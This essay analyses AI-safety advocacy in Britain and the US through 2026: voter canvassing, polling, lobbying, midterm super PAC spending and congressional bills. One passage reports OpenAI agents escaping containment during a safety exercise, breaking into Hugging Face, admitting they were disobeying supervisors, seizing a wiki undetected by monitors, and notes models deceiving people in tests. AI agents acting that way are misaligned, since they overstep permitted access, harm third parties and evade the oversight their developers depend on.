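A volunteer with about 160 hours of canvassing experience reported in spring 2026 that voters had become surprisingly open to talking about the risks of AI. The volunteer was campaigning in New York for Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who favours AI safety rules. About 90 percent of the voters who stopped to talk stayed for the whole conversation, which the volunteer had never seen with any other issue. The volunteer estimated that four to eight people an hour left noticeably more likely to vote for Bores.

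The volunteer was less blunt than Soares would be, and usually told voters that we could lose control of AI and that the companies making it don't know how it works. The volunteer didn't ask voters to worry more about extinction than unemployment, and thought that telling them everyone would die soon would only discourage them. The volunteer knew of no other volunteer who mentioned extinction explicitly.

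Sceptical readers doubted that voters had understood the message. One suspected that most people who hear "loss of control" think of employers, governments and big companies using AI in ways they can't influence, rather than of AI acting on its own. Another has found that ordinary people ask whether AI will take over the world almost as readily as whether it will take their jobs, but take the question about jobs more seriously. These are anecdotes, and people who stop for a political flyer are unusually willing to talk.

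### What the polls measure

Polls suggest that concern about extinction is now common in the United States. In a 2023 YouGov survey of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, about the same share as the seven in ten who said in its March poll that AI would cut jobs. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a somewhat lower figure. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

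The poll questions are worded too differently for these figures to show exactly how fast concern has grown. A question about concern is also ambiguous, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said extinction from AI was likely.

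Just 6 percent of the same voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. So only about one in fourteen of the 27 percent who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than among voters in general. Convincing people that AI could kill everyone seems to do little by itself to make them vote on it.

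Concern has also grown unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about extinction rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Three years of public warnings from campaigners and the heads of AI companies have produced no visible change among conservatives. In a study of 16 worries about AI using data from October 2025, Travis M. found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, so the divide may be recent or specific to extinction. By September 2026 it extended to AI risks in general. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called these risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

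Many people accept the warning but not MIRI's call to stop development. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 30 percent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In the Quinnipiac survey, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI. Advocates who open with bioweapons or cyberattacks therefore start with the more common fear.

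### A voter and a legislator

The message test's results are compatible with ControlAI's signatures. The test measured which single sentence, with no speaker and no supporting evidence, seemed most likely to make a member of the public act, whereas a parliamentarian in one of ControlAI's briefings can ask questions and gets a small, specific request.

The two campaigns also need different results. Public pressure works only if many people care enough about AI to write letters or change their votes, and The Argument's figures suggest that fear of extinction rarely has that effect. But a single convinced legislator can ask a question in Parliament the following week. The 2021 experiment with state legislators is closer to persuading a legislator in this way than the message test is, but none of its emails mentioned extinction.

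Still, if thoughts of death make listeners defensive, they should make legislators defensive too, though an advocate who meets them in person can notice this and slow down or change the subject. Legislators also care what voters think of them. The members of Congress who praised the book in private but wouldn't endorse it may have fully believed it and worried about looking foolish. Public concern about AI's effects on jobs and children may have to make the subject respectable before a private argument about extinction can lead these members to act publicly.

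Some of the rejection that advocates remember may have been a reaction to the policies they proposed. Green-Lowe's team got its blank stares in Washington when it proposed a ban or a pause. ControlAI's British advisers started with extinction but at first asked only for regulation that the government had already promised. Their results suggest that a campaign can be blunt about the danger if its first request is modest.

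Many officials have probably never heard a plain warning that AI could cause human extinction. The head of the French group searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1 percent described a danger to humanity's existence, though about 7 percent mentioned something like loss of control. In another consultation, about ten organisations wrote a joint submission that named no specific danger, although most of them had signed a public call for limits on AI. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest of the document. The French group refused to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

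A campaign could learn more by choosing at random how each briefing begins, which nobody appears to have tried. Half of the legislators would hear about extinction first and the other half about children or cyberattacks, and all would get the same request at the end.

### If the forecast fails

A legislator who repeats a warning of extinction risks their reputation. If ten years pass and AI has killed nobody, colleagues may remember the warning as a false alarm and pay less attention to the next one. Forecasts with dates carry the most risk because listeners can check them. The official at Soares's dinner, for example, spoke of three years.

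The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no date. Its prediction applies only if someone builds superintelligence, so ten years in which nobody did would not refute it. The drawback is that hardly anything else would refute it either. If governments prevent superintelligence, critics can always say that it would have been harmless.

Soares answers that humanity may not get another chance to respond, so keeping quiet is the greater risk. He admits he doesn't know how soon superintelligence will arrive. He also thinks milder warnings damage an advocate's credibility, because listeners sense that the advocate is confused or dishonest. This is a good argument for naming the danger, but it doesn't justify sounding certain about it. Soares grants that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash.

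García Martínez advises advocates to tell legislators how sure they are of each claim and to admit when a question is outside their expertise. An advocate can say that leading scientists think AI could kill everyone, and that their reasons are convincing, without claiming that it will happen. After ten years without a catastrophe, a legislator could repeat that statement with much less embarrassment than MIRI's version.

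The head of the French group would also like AI safety researchers to publish specific predictions about nearer events, so that officials can see whose forecasts come true before the largest one is due. The group's head thinks researchers missed an opportunity when AI began to solve the Erdős problems, a famous collection of open questions in mathematics. Those who had publicly predicted it could have gone back to the officials who doubted them.

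## How much do constituents and industry lobbyists count?

A briefing takes 45 minutes of a legislator's year. Throughout the rest of the year, constituents write to the office, and companies that build or invest in AI hire lobbyists, meet ministers and finance election campaigns. A briefing may leave a legislator worried about extinction, but voters and companies help determine whether the legislator acts on that worry.

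### Emails from constituents

ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them a tool for writing to politicians. Such tools usually ask for a postcode, look up the legislator who represents it and open a draft email, which the sender can edit or send as it is. This takes a minute or two, so people who would never write a letter will do it. But staff soon recognise a text they have seen many times, and can send everyone the same reply.

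British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. lgonza and a co-author estimate that these led directly to between five and ten signatures on ControlAI's statement, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. ControlAI's briefings produced about one signature for every two meetings. If an email takes two minutes, each signature took supporters between 33 and 67 hours. Two advisers spend three hours in two briefings, though arranging the meetings takes them much longer. But ControlAI doesn't pay for the supporters' time, and few of them could have given a briefing.

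The estimate probably misses some of the emails' influence. An MP who has heard from a few constituents may be more willing to meet ControlAI, and any signature that follows will count as a result of the meeting. The campaign was also small. Its 10,000 emails would be about 15 per MP if spread evenly over all 650, and some offices receive 1,000 or more emails a month. Friends of the Earth had 200,000 letter-writers, or nearly 490 for each MP who signed its motion.

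Even a large organisation can struggle to turn public support into emails. Greenpeace's 2023 climate campaign in Britain had 2,500 trained volunteers and collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but its supporters sent election candidates only 10,315 emails. People on ControlAI's much smaller British list sent about as many.

In the United States, ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking officials to support a ban on superintelligence. It doesn't say how many officials acted in response. If every message had gone to Congress, each of the 535 members would have received about 365. An office would notice that many in the week before a vote, but could easily overlook them if they arrived over many months. Unlike the citizens whose emails changed votes in New Hampshire, ControlAI's supporters have mostly written about a statement, or about a ban that was not close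 to a vote.

### Meetings with British ministers

British ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations. Lgonza and a co-author went through the lists for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, and found at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and about one with ControlAI. The science and technology department accounted for 314 of them, or roughly five a week. Industry outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, while all organisations outside the industry combined had 28.

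These figures are not fully consistent. With 28 meetings on one side, a ratio of 8.7 to one implies about 244 on the other, well short of 314. Some meetings may have had several participants, or guests who belonged to neither group. The imbalance would remain large even if many meetings were miscounted, but the people who counted them also work with ControlAI.

The comparison between companies' meetings and ControlAI's is not like for like. Companies concentrate on ministers, and ControlAI on backbenchers and peers, with whom it held most of its 160 or so meetings. MPs who are not ministers don't have to disclose whom they meet, so nobody knows how often companies saw the same people. The lists of ministers' meetings also leave out informal conversations and meetings with ministers' political advisers. The true number of industry contacts is therefore higher than the lists show, but ControlAI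 also has more access to Parliament than a single ministerial meeting suggests.

A meeting about AI may have nothing to do with safety. A minister might discuss where to put a data centre or how hospitals could use a product, and seeing potential investors is part of the job. Not all companies dismiss extinction risk when they talk to ministers, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement. Some of the 28 outside meetings, though, were presumably with people who have no interest in extinction risk.

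Ministers decide whether the government will legislate, and they hear about AI mostly from companies that sell it. This may help explain why ControlAI has had more success with backbenchers than with the government. But ministers also want economic growth, and might have put off binding regulation even without lobbying.

### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending each quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. MIRI expected to spend slightly less than $7.5 million on all its work in 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*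 (2026).

The wider industry spends much more. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. A former employee of the Center for AI Policy roughly estimated that the whole AI safety field spends that much on direct advocacy in a year.

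But companies spend this money on lobbying about social media, competition law, chip exports and government contracts, not just on opposing warnings of extinction. They also disagree about regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. Anthropic has supported state laws that require AI companies to disclose more about their systems.

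The industry's spending has not won it everything it wanted. Many companies would like one federal law that overrides the states' rules on AI, but attempts to pass one had repeatedly failed by April 2026, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. Lobbyists can block a bill more easily than they can get one passed, since persuading one committee chair may be enough. They had many potential targets, as members had introduced at least 99 bills on AI in the current Congress by October, about half of them meant to reduce harm.

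### Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte

In 2023 Congressman Ted Lieu, one of the few legislators to sign the statement on extinction risk, said the most advanced AI models had him "freaked out", and called for regulation. A year later, when he and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were leading a House task force on AI, he was less sure. Lieu told Politico that perhaps people should be scared of these models, but that before legislating "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

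Obernolte went further in April 2024, calling it "the wrong path" to make developers get a licence for the most advanced models. He thought his colleagues had become more realistic. He said AI could have very serious consequences, but that they did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

Both men spoke after a long lobbying effort by IBM and Meta. Nvidia, several start-ups, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch supported it. Their lobbyists presented AI more as a business opportunity than as a threat to human existence, and warned that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China. Obernolte had been talking to IBM and its allies for months.

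The lobbying probably had some influence, but it can't explain everything. Lieu already had doubts about extinction in November 2023, and Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, could form his own opinion without IBM. Lieu's remark is also a criticism of the people who had been warning him, because they had made him afraid without describing the harm precisely enough for him to write a law against it.

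On 23 July 2026, Congressman Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) explains that the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The announcement's headline refers to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, so Lieu evidently no longer thinks the threat is too vague for a bill.

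ControlAI and MIRI want to prevent superintelligence because they doubt anyone could switch it off. Lieu's bill would instead require developers to make sure they can. If lobbyists did talk Lieu out of regulating advanced AI in 2024, the effect lasted about two years. It is less clear whether Obernolte has also changed his position.

### The industry's case

The lobbyists' argument in 2024 was partly about evidence. No AI system has come close to killing everyone, and the warnings are about machines that nobody has built. A licensing system would immediately delay useful products, and it might let Chinese companies catch up. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can reasonably ask for better evidence before accepting those drawbacks.

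Campaigners reply that conclusive evidence of extinction would come too late, and that AI systems have already deceived people in tests. This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it supports some measures better than others. A legislator who is only half convinced might accept a requirement to keep an off switch, which would do little harm if the danger turned out not to be real, but would need far more confidence to vote for a permanent ban.

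The second argument is that regulation protects established companies from competition. Big investors in AI start-ups believe this, as Gage explains in *The AI Factions* (2026), a guide to the groups that fight over AI policy. An audit may cost a company with 20 employees about as much as one with 5,000. A company that lets anyone download its models would also struggle to comply with rules about how people use them. On this view, the leading companies can protect their position by frightening politicians.

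In September 2026, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* described some Republicans in Congress who trusted the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies so much that they dismissed the companies' apocalyptic warnings as a money grab.

The suspicion is most plausible for Anthropic, which warns about catastrophe, funds a group that campaigns for regulation, and could afford to comply with most rules. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI's president has given $25 million to the other side. It fits MIRI and ControlAI least, since the halt they want would hurt the leading companies most. A legislator should check whether a bill would burden small companies without good reason. But a warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and investors in start-ups have financial reasons to reject it.

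### Money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also spent heavily on the congressional elections of November 2026 through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

The largest network on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard. It began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the network's purpose as blocking state rules on AI and punishing lawmakers who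 promote them.

Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

The elections drew money from both sides of the debate over AI regulation, although in October the head of a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety complained to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Gage, whose count differs from Sataua's, gives $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for the groups that favour safety rules or oppose the companies' power. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October.

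Some of those donors are researchers at AI companies. Another donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, told Curi he donated because he feared that a rich and "ruthless" opponent would keep politicians from speaking. He had watched the cryptocurrency industry do this in 2024.

Safety money is hard to separate from industry money because Anthropic is a source of both. It gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic did not allow the money to be spent on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) treats Anthropic as part of the industry, and calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

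Most of the spending came months before November. In June, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary in the state. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who held similar views and had also campaigned on AI safety. But another state legislator thinking of sponsoring such a law would have noticed the spending against Bores and his defeat.

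Both networks then held back. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's calculation.

| Group | Results in the general election |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Its candidates lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Its winners were nearly all in safe seats. |
| Public First | Democrats it backed won in California, Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Four of its five best-known Republicans lost. |
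| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost. |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost. |

Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where it and an allied group spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

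Gage warns against treating the smaller groups' perfect record as proof that opposing the AI industry wins elections. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and all but one of the defeated candidates were Republicans. The swing to Democrats can't explain the exception, the loss of California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. The 11 defeats involved only ten people because Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, appears on both groups' lists.

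Public First's results also look much as they would if its money had made no difference, since the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it spent about $857,000 on a Republican, while Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, who won.

Win rates are also misleading because they include uncompetitive races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, could claim a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

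In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, note that even more people named other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They think it is unclear how much AI affected the results. The Center had good reason to claim a victory, so its caution is more believable.

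The poll question also combined AI with data centres, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day. People object to data centres because of their effects on the environment and on life nearby. A legislator can learn from such results that it is safe to criticise AI companies, but not that voters want action to prevent extinction.

The companies are paying attention to voters too. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told Axios in April that politicians usually follow voters and "will move very quickly if they see voter sentiment". Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

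Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. White argues that the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress comes largely from members' fear of them, and that their losses have reduced that power. The same is probably true of Leading the Future. A member of Congress who has heard a briefing on superintelligence now has less reason to fear that an $8 million campaign would succeed, though facing one would still be unpleasant.

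## Did outreach or events move Congress in 2026?

In 2026, members of Congress who had mostly asked nervous questions about AI began to propose kill switches, a new federal department and a ban on superintelligence. By then campaigners had been briefing congressional offices for three years. But in the same months, AI agents broke into a company's computers, and employees of a leading AI company warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Knowing where Congress started and the order of events helps in judging what the campaigners contributed.

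### Congress before the shocks

A House hearing on AI and China in June 2025 was an early sign that some members took the danger seriously. Raja Krishnamoorthi played his clip from *The Matrix* there and, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, promised a bill to require human-level AI to be "aligned with human values". Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of automating AI research, and Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

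Much of the alarm came from one witness, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, told him his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. So an advocate can alarm legislators at a hearing, at least when a committee has invited him. The rest of Congress did not share the alarm, and was considering a ten-year block on state AI laws that same week.

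In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI to check how common such views were in Congress. Anthropic's Claude searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took human-level AI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on China. The exercise cost about $300. Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members.

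The review names 21 members who took human-level AI seriously. Fourteen of them had at least some concern about safety. The other seven showed little, and most of them cared mainly about beating China. Awareness of human-level AI did not follow party lines, but the members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats.

The reviewer checked many of the quotations and some of the scores and found few errors, but admits that the scores are noisy. A reader who works in politics pointed out that a member of Congress can express concern about an issue and then vote against every bill that addresses it. Some entries also rest on little evidence. Tokuda's is based on a handful of statements, perhaps mainly what she said to Beall. Johnson is missing, although he had told the hearing that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. Either the models missed him or he had become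 less alarmed within six months.

Anusha Mathur of the news site NOTUS collected public statements and bills from 256 representatives and senators and, apparently in June 2026, classified each member by hand as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of either party held the other party's typical view.

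Mathur calls the method inherently subjective, and the labels depended partly on how members wanted to look. Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", often after their press staff sent anxious messages. One of these Democrats was Dave Min of California, who had said in April that he feared AI would leave us with "a revolution on our hands".

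The two surveys are compatible because they measure different things. A Democrat who worries about electricity bills counts as critical of AI in Mathur's survey but would score low on existential risk in the January review. Neither followed the same members over time, so neither can show who changed their mind.

### Three shocks

By mid-April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it released only to selected customers because it seemed able to break into the systems of banks and governments. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that members of a House Oversight subcommittee discussed AI with executives and academics on 16 April. Many of them worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who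 founded a technology think tank, told them he didn't think AI would kill everyone. Beall was there again, but the article describes him warning about America losing its competitive edge.

Senator Josh Hawley told Raw Story that the AI Risk Evaluation Act, his bill with Richard Blumenthal, was "pretty modest" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). The executive branch acted faster than Congress. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review and imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos from the public. The administration lifted the controls around the start of July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

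That month more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that they were looking for answers to the task OpenAI had set them, and that they acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system detected this, and two outside researchers discovered it by searching the internet. Campaigners had warned for years that such behaviour might happen, or had pointed to small tests where it did, and they could now cite a case with a real victim.

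On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. British MPs later raised Hubinger's estimate of the risk with their prime minister. Common Dreams reported that Marks said developers kept going partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believed less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first.

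The order of events matters for what follows:

| Date in 2026 | Outside Congress | In Congress |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos | House roundtable; Lieu and Obernolte introduce a broad AI bill |
| June | Executive order on voluntary reviews | Obernolte and Trahan publish a draft bill |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act; Klobuchar says a bill with Thune is coming |
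| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | Sanders announces a ban on superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Dozens of members call for action within three days |
| 16 September | | Private Senate briefing |
| 23 September | | Sanders and Casar release their bill |
| 29 September | | Klobuchar and Cruz say their talks are at a standstill |
| November | Democrats win both chambers | Candidates for Senate leader compete over AI plans |

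### The Sanders bill and the Senate briefing

Bernie Sanders announced his proposed ban on artificial superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. The bill he released with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying such systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

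The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Like Sobel's bill in Britain, it faces the problem that nobody may know a system has that ability until the system exists. It would therefore ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models have deceived people in tests, so a broad reading of that list could ban products already on sale.

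Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. A Google DeepMind engineer said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Some campaigners were less enthusiastic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

A week before releasing the bill, Sanders invited senators of both parties to hear Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The briefing was announced as an hour-long private session with no speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. By contrast, Schumer's 2023 forums had featured technology executives prominently. Sanders's speakers were well chosen, since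 they included a famous scientist, a campaigner and someone who could describe in detail what the agents had done.

It is also hard to assess. Cappelletti confirms that Sanders hosted colleagues, but there is no public list of who attended. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls Schumer's choice to do so much of the Senate's AI work in private a consequential mistake. Hickok and Rotenberg had complained to him in 2023 about his off-the-record meetings. Privacy may let a senator ask a naive question without embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the senators who attended with those who didn't.

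Sanders was still calling for a ban in December. His bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and, like all unpassed bills, it will lapse when that Congress ends in January.

### The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill

The proposal with the best chance of passing came from people with much more power over the Senate's agenda. John Thune was the majority leader, and Ted Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, which handles most AI bills. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had worked with Thune on an AI bill before 2025. In June 2025 Thune was still urging a "light touch" (Axios, *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*, 2025), and Cruz said he was only interested in regulation of that kind.

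The International Association of Privacy Professionals, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes the three senators' bill largely to Coxon's resignation, but they were planning it before then. In July 2026 the news service Newsquawk relayed a report from the Washington outlet Punchbowl that the senators had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had delayed it. The company wanted developers to disclose risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. On 30 July, almost six weeks before Coxon resigned, Klobuchar told a hearing that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess, according to Whitford (2026) in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*.

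Coxon's warning drew more attention to the bill. Two days later, sources told Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it within a week. But Cruz described it as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a narrower worry than losing control of AI. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text.

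The draft would have given developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they were taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, but would have overridden state AI laws. Many of the people who most wanted federal rules found that trade hard to accept. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to the Senate, citing the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers. They asked for binding standards and independent audits, and urged senators to let states go further than Congress.

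By then the senators were arguing over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said a committee could not consider the bill until the session after the election. In late November Senate Democrats were debating how to set AI guardrails in the next Congress (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

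### Older bills and new converts

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a temporary, bipartisan select committee on AI. Solender (2026) wrote in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that lawmakers were at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

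Most of the more concrete proposals already existed. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill, and wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger to computer systems. Ted Lieu promoted the kill switch bill he had introduced with Moran in July. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte championed the Frontier Act, a comprehensive bill whose draft they had released for comment in June, according to Roll Call (2026). Solender (2026) concluded in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had revived existing proposals. Axios reported in *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) that Lieu and Obernolte had also introduced a bill in April to enact many of their task force's 2024 recommendations.

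Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to ask the Senate to pass another kill switch bill without a formal vote, a process that a single objection can block. His bill would leave the companies in control of the switch. He thought anything more ambitious would be "impossible" before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

After the Democrats' victory, AI became an issue in the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee in a letter to both men, released on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human control. Van Hollen replied with a plan for independent evaluation of AI companies, liability for developers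 and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). By December, Moran had joined two Democrats, Don Beyer and George Whitesides, to launch a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*).

### Who moved first?

If events alone moved Congress, members should have responded soon after each one, whether or not campaigners had reached them. If earlier outreach had prepared some members, those members should have responded first and made demands similar to the campaigners'. If warnings persuaded members because they came from insiders, the largest response should have followed Coxon's resignation, and many of the members who responded should be ones who had ignored the same warning from campaigners.

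The January review predates all three shocks, so it allows a rough test. Six of the proposals under discussion in September dealt with dangerous advanced AI: the two Senate bills above, the Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills, the Frontier Act and Kennedy's kill switch. Five of their twelve main sponsors (Sanders, Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran) were among the 21 members on the January list. About 4 percent of Congress was on that list, so a random group of twelve members would usually include one of them or none.

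Members who already took the subject seriously were therefore much more likely to lead. This is partly circular, because Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill probably helped put them on the list. Without them, the count is three out of ten, still far more than would be expected by chance. This is strong evidence against the idea that events moved members regardless of what they already thought.

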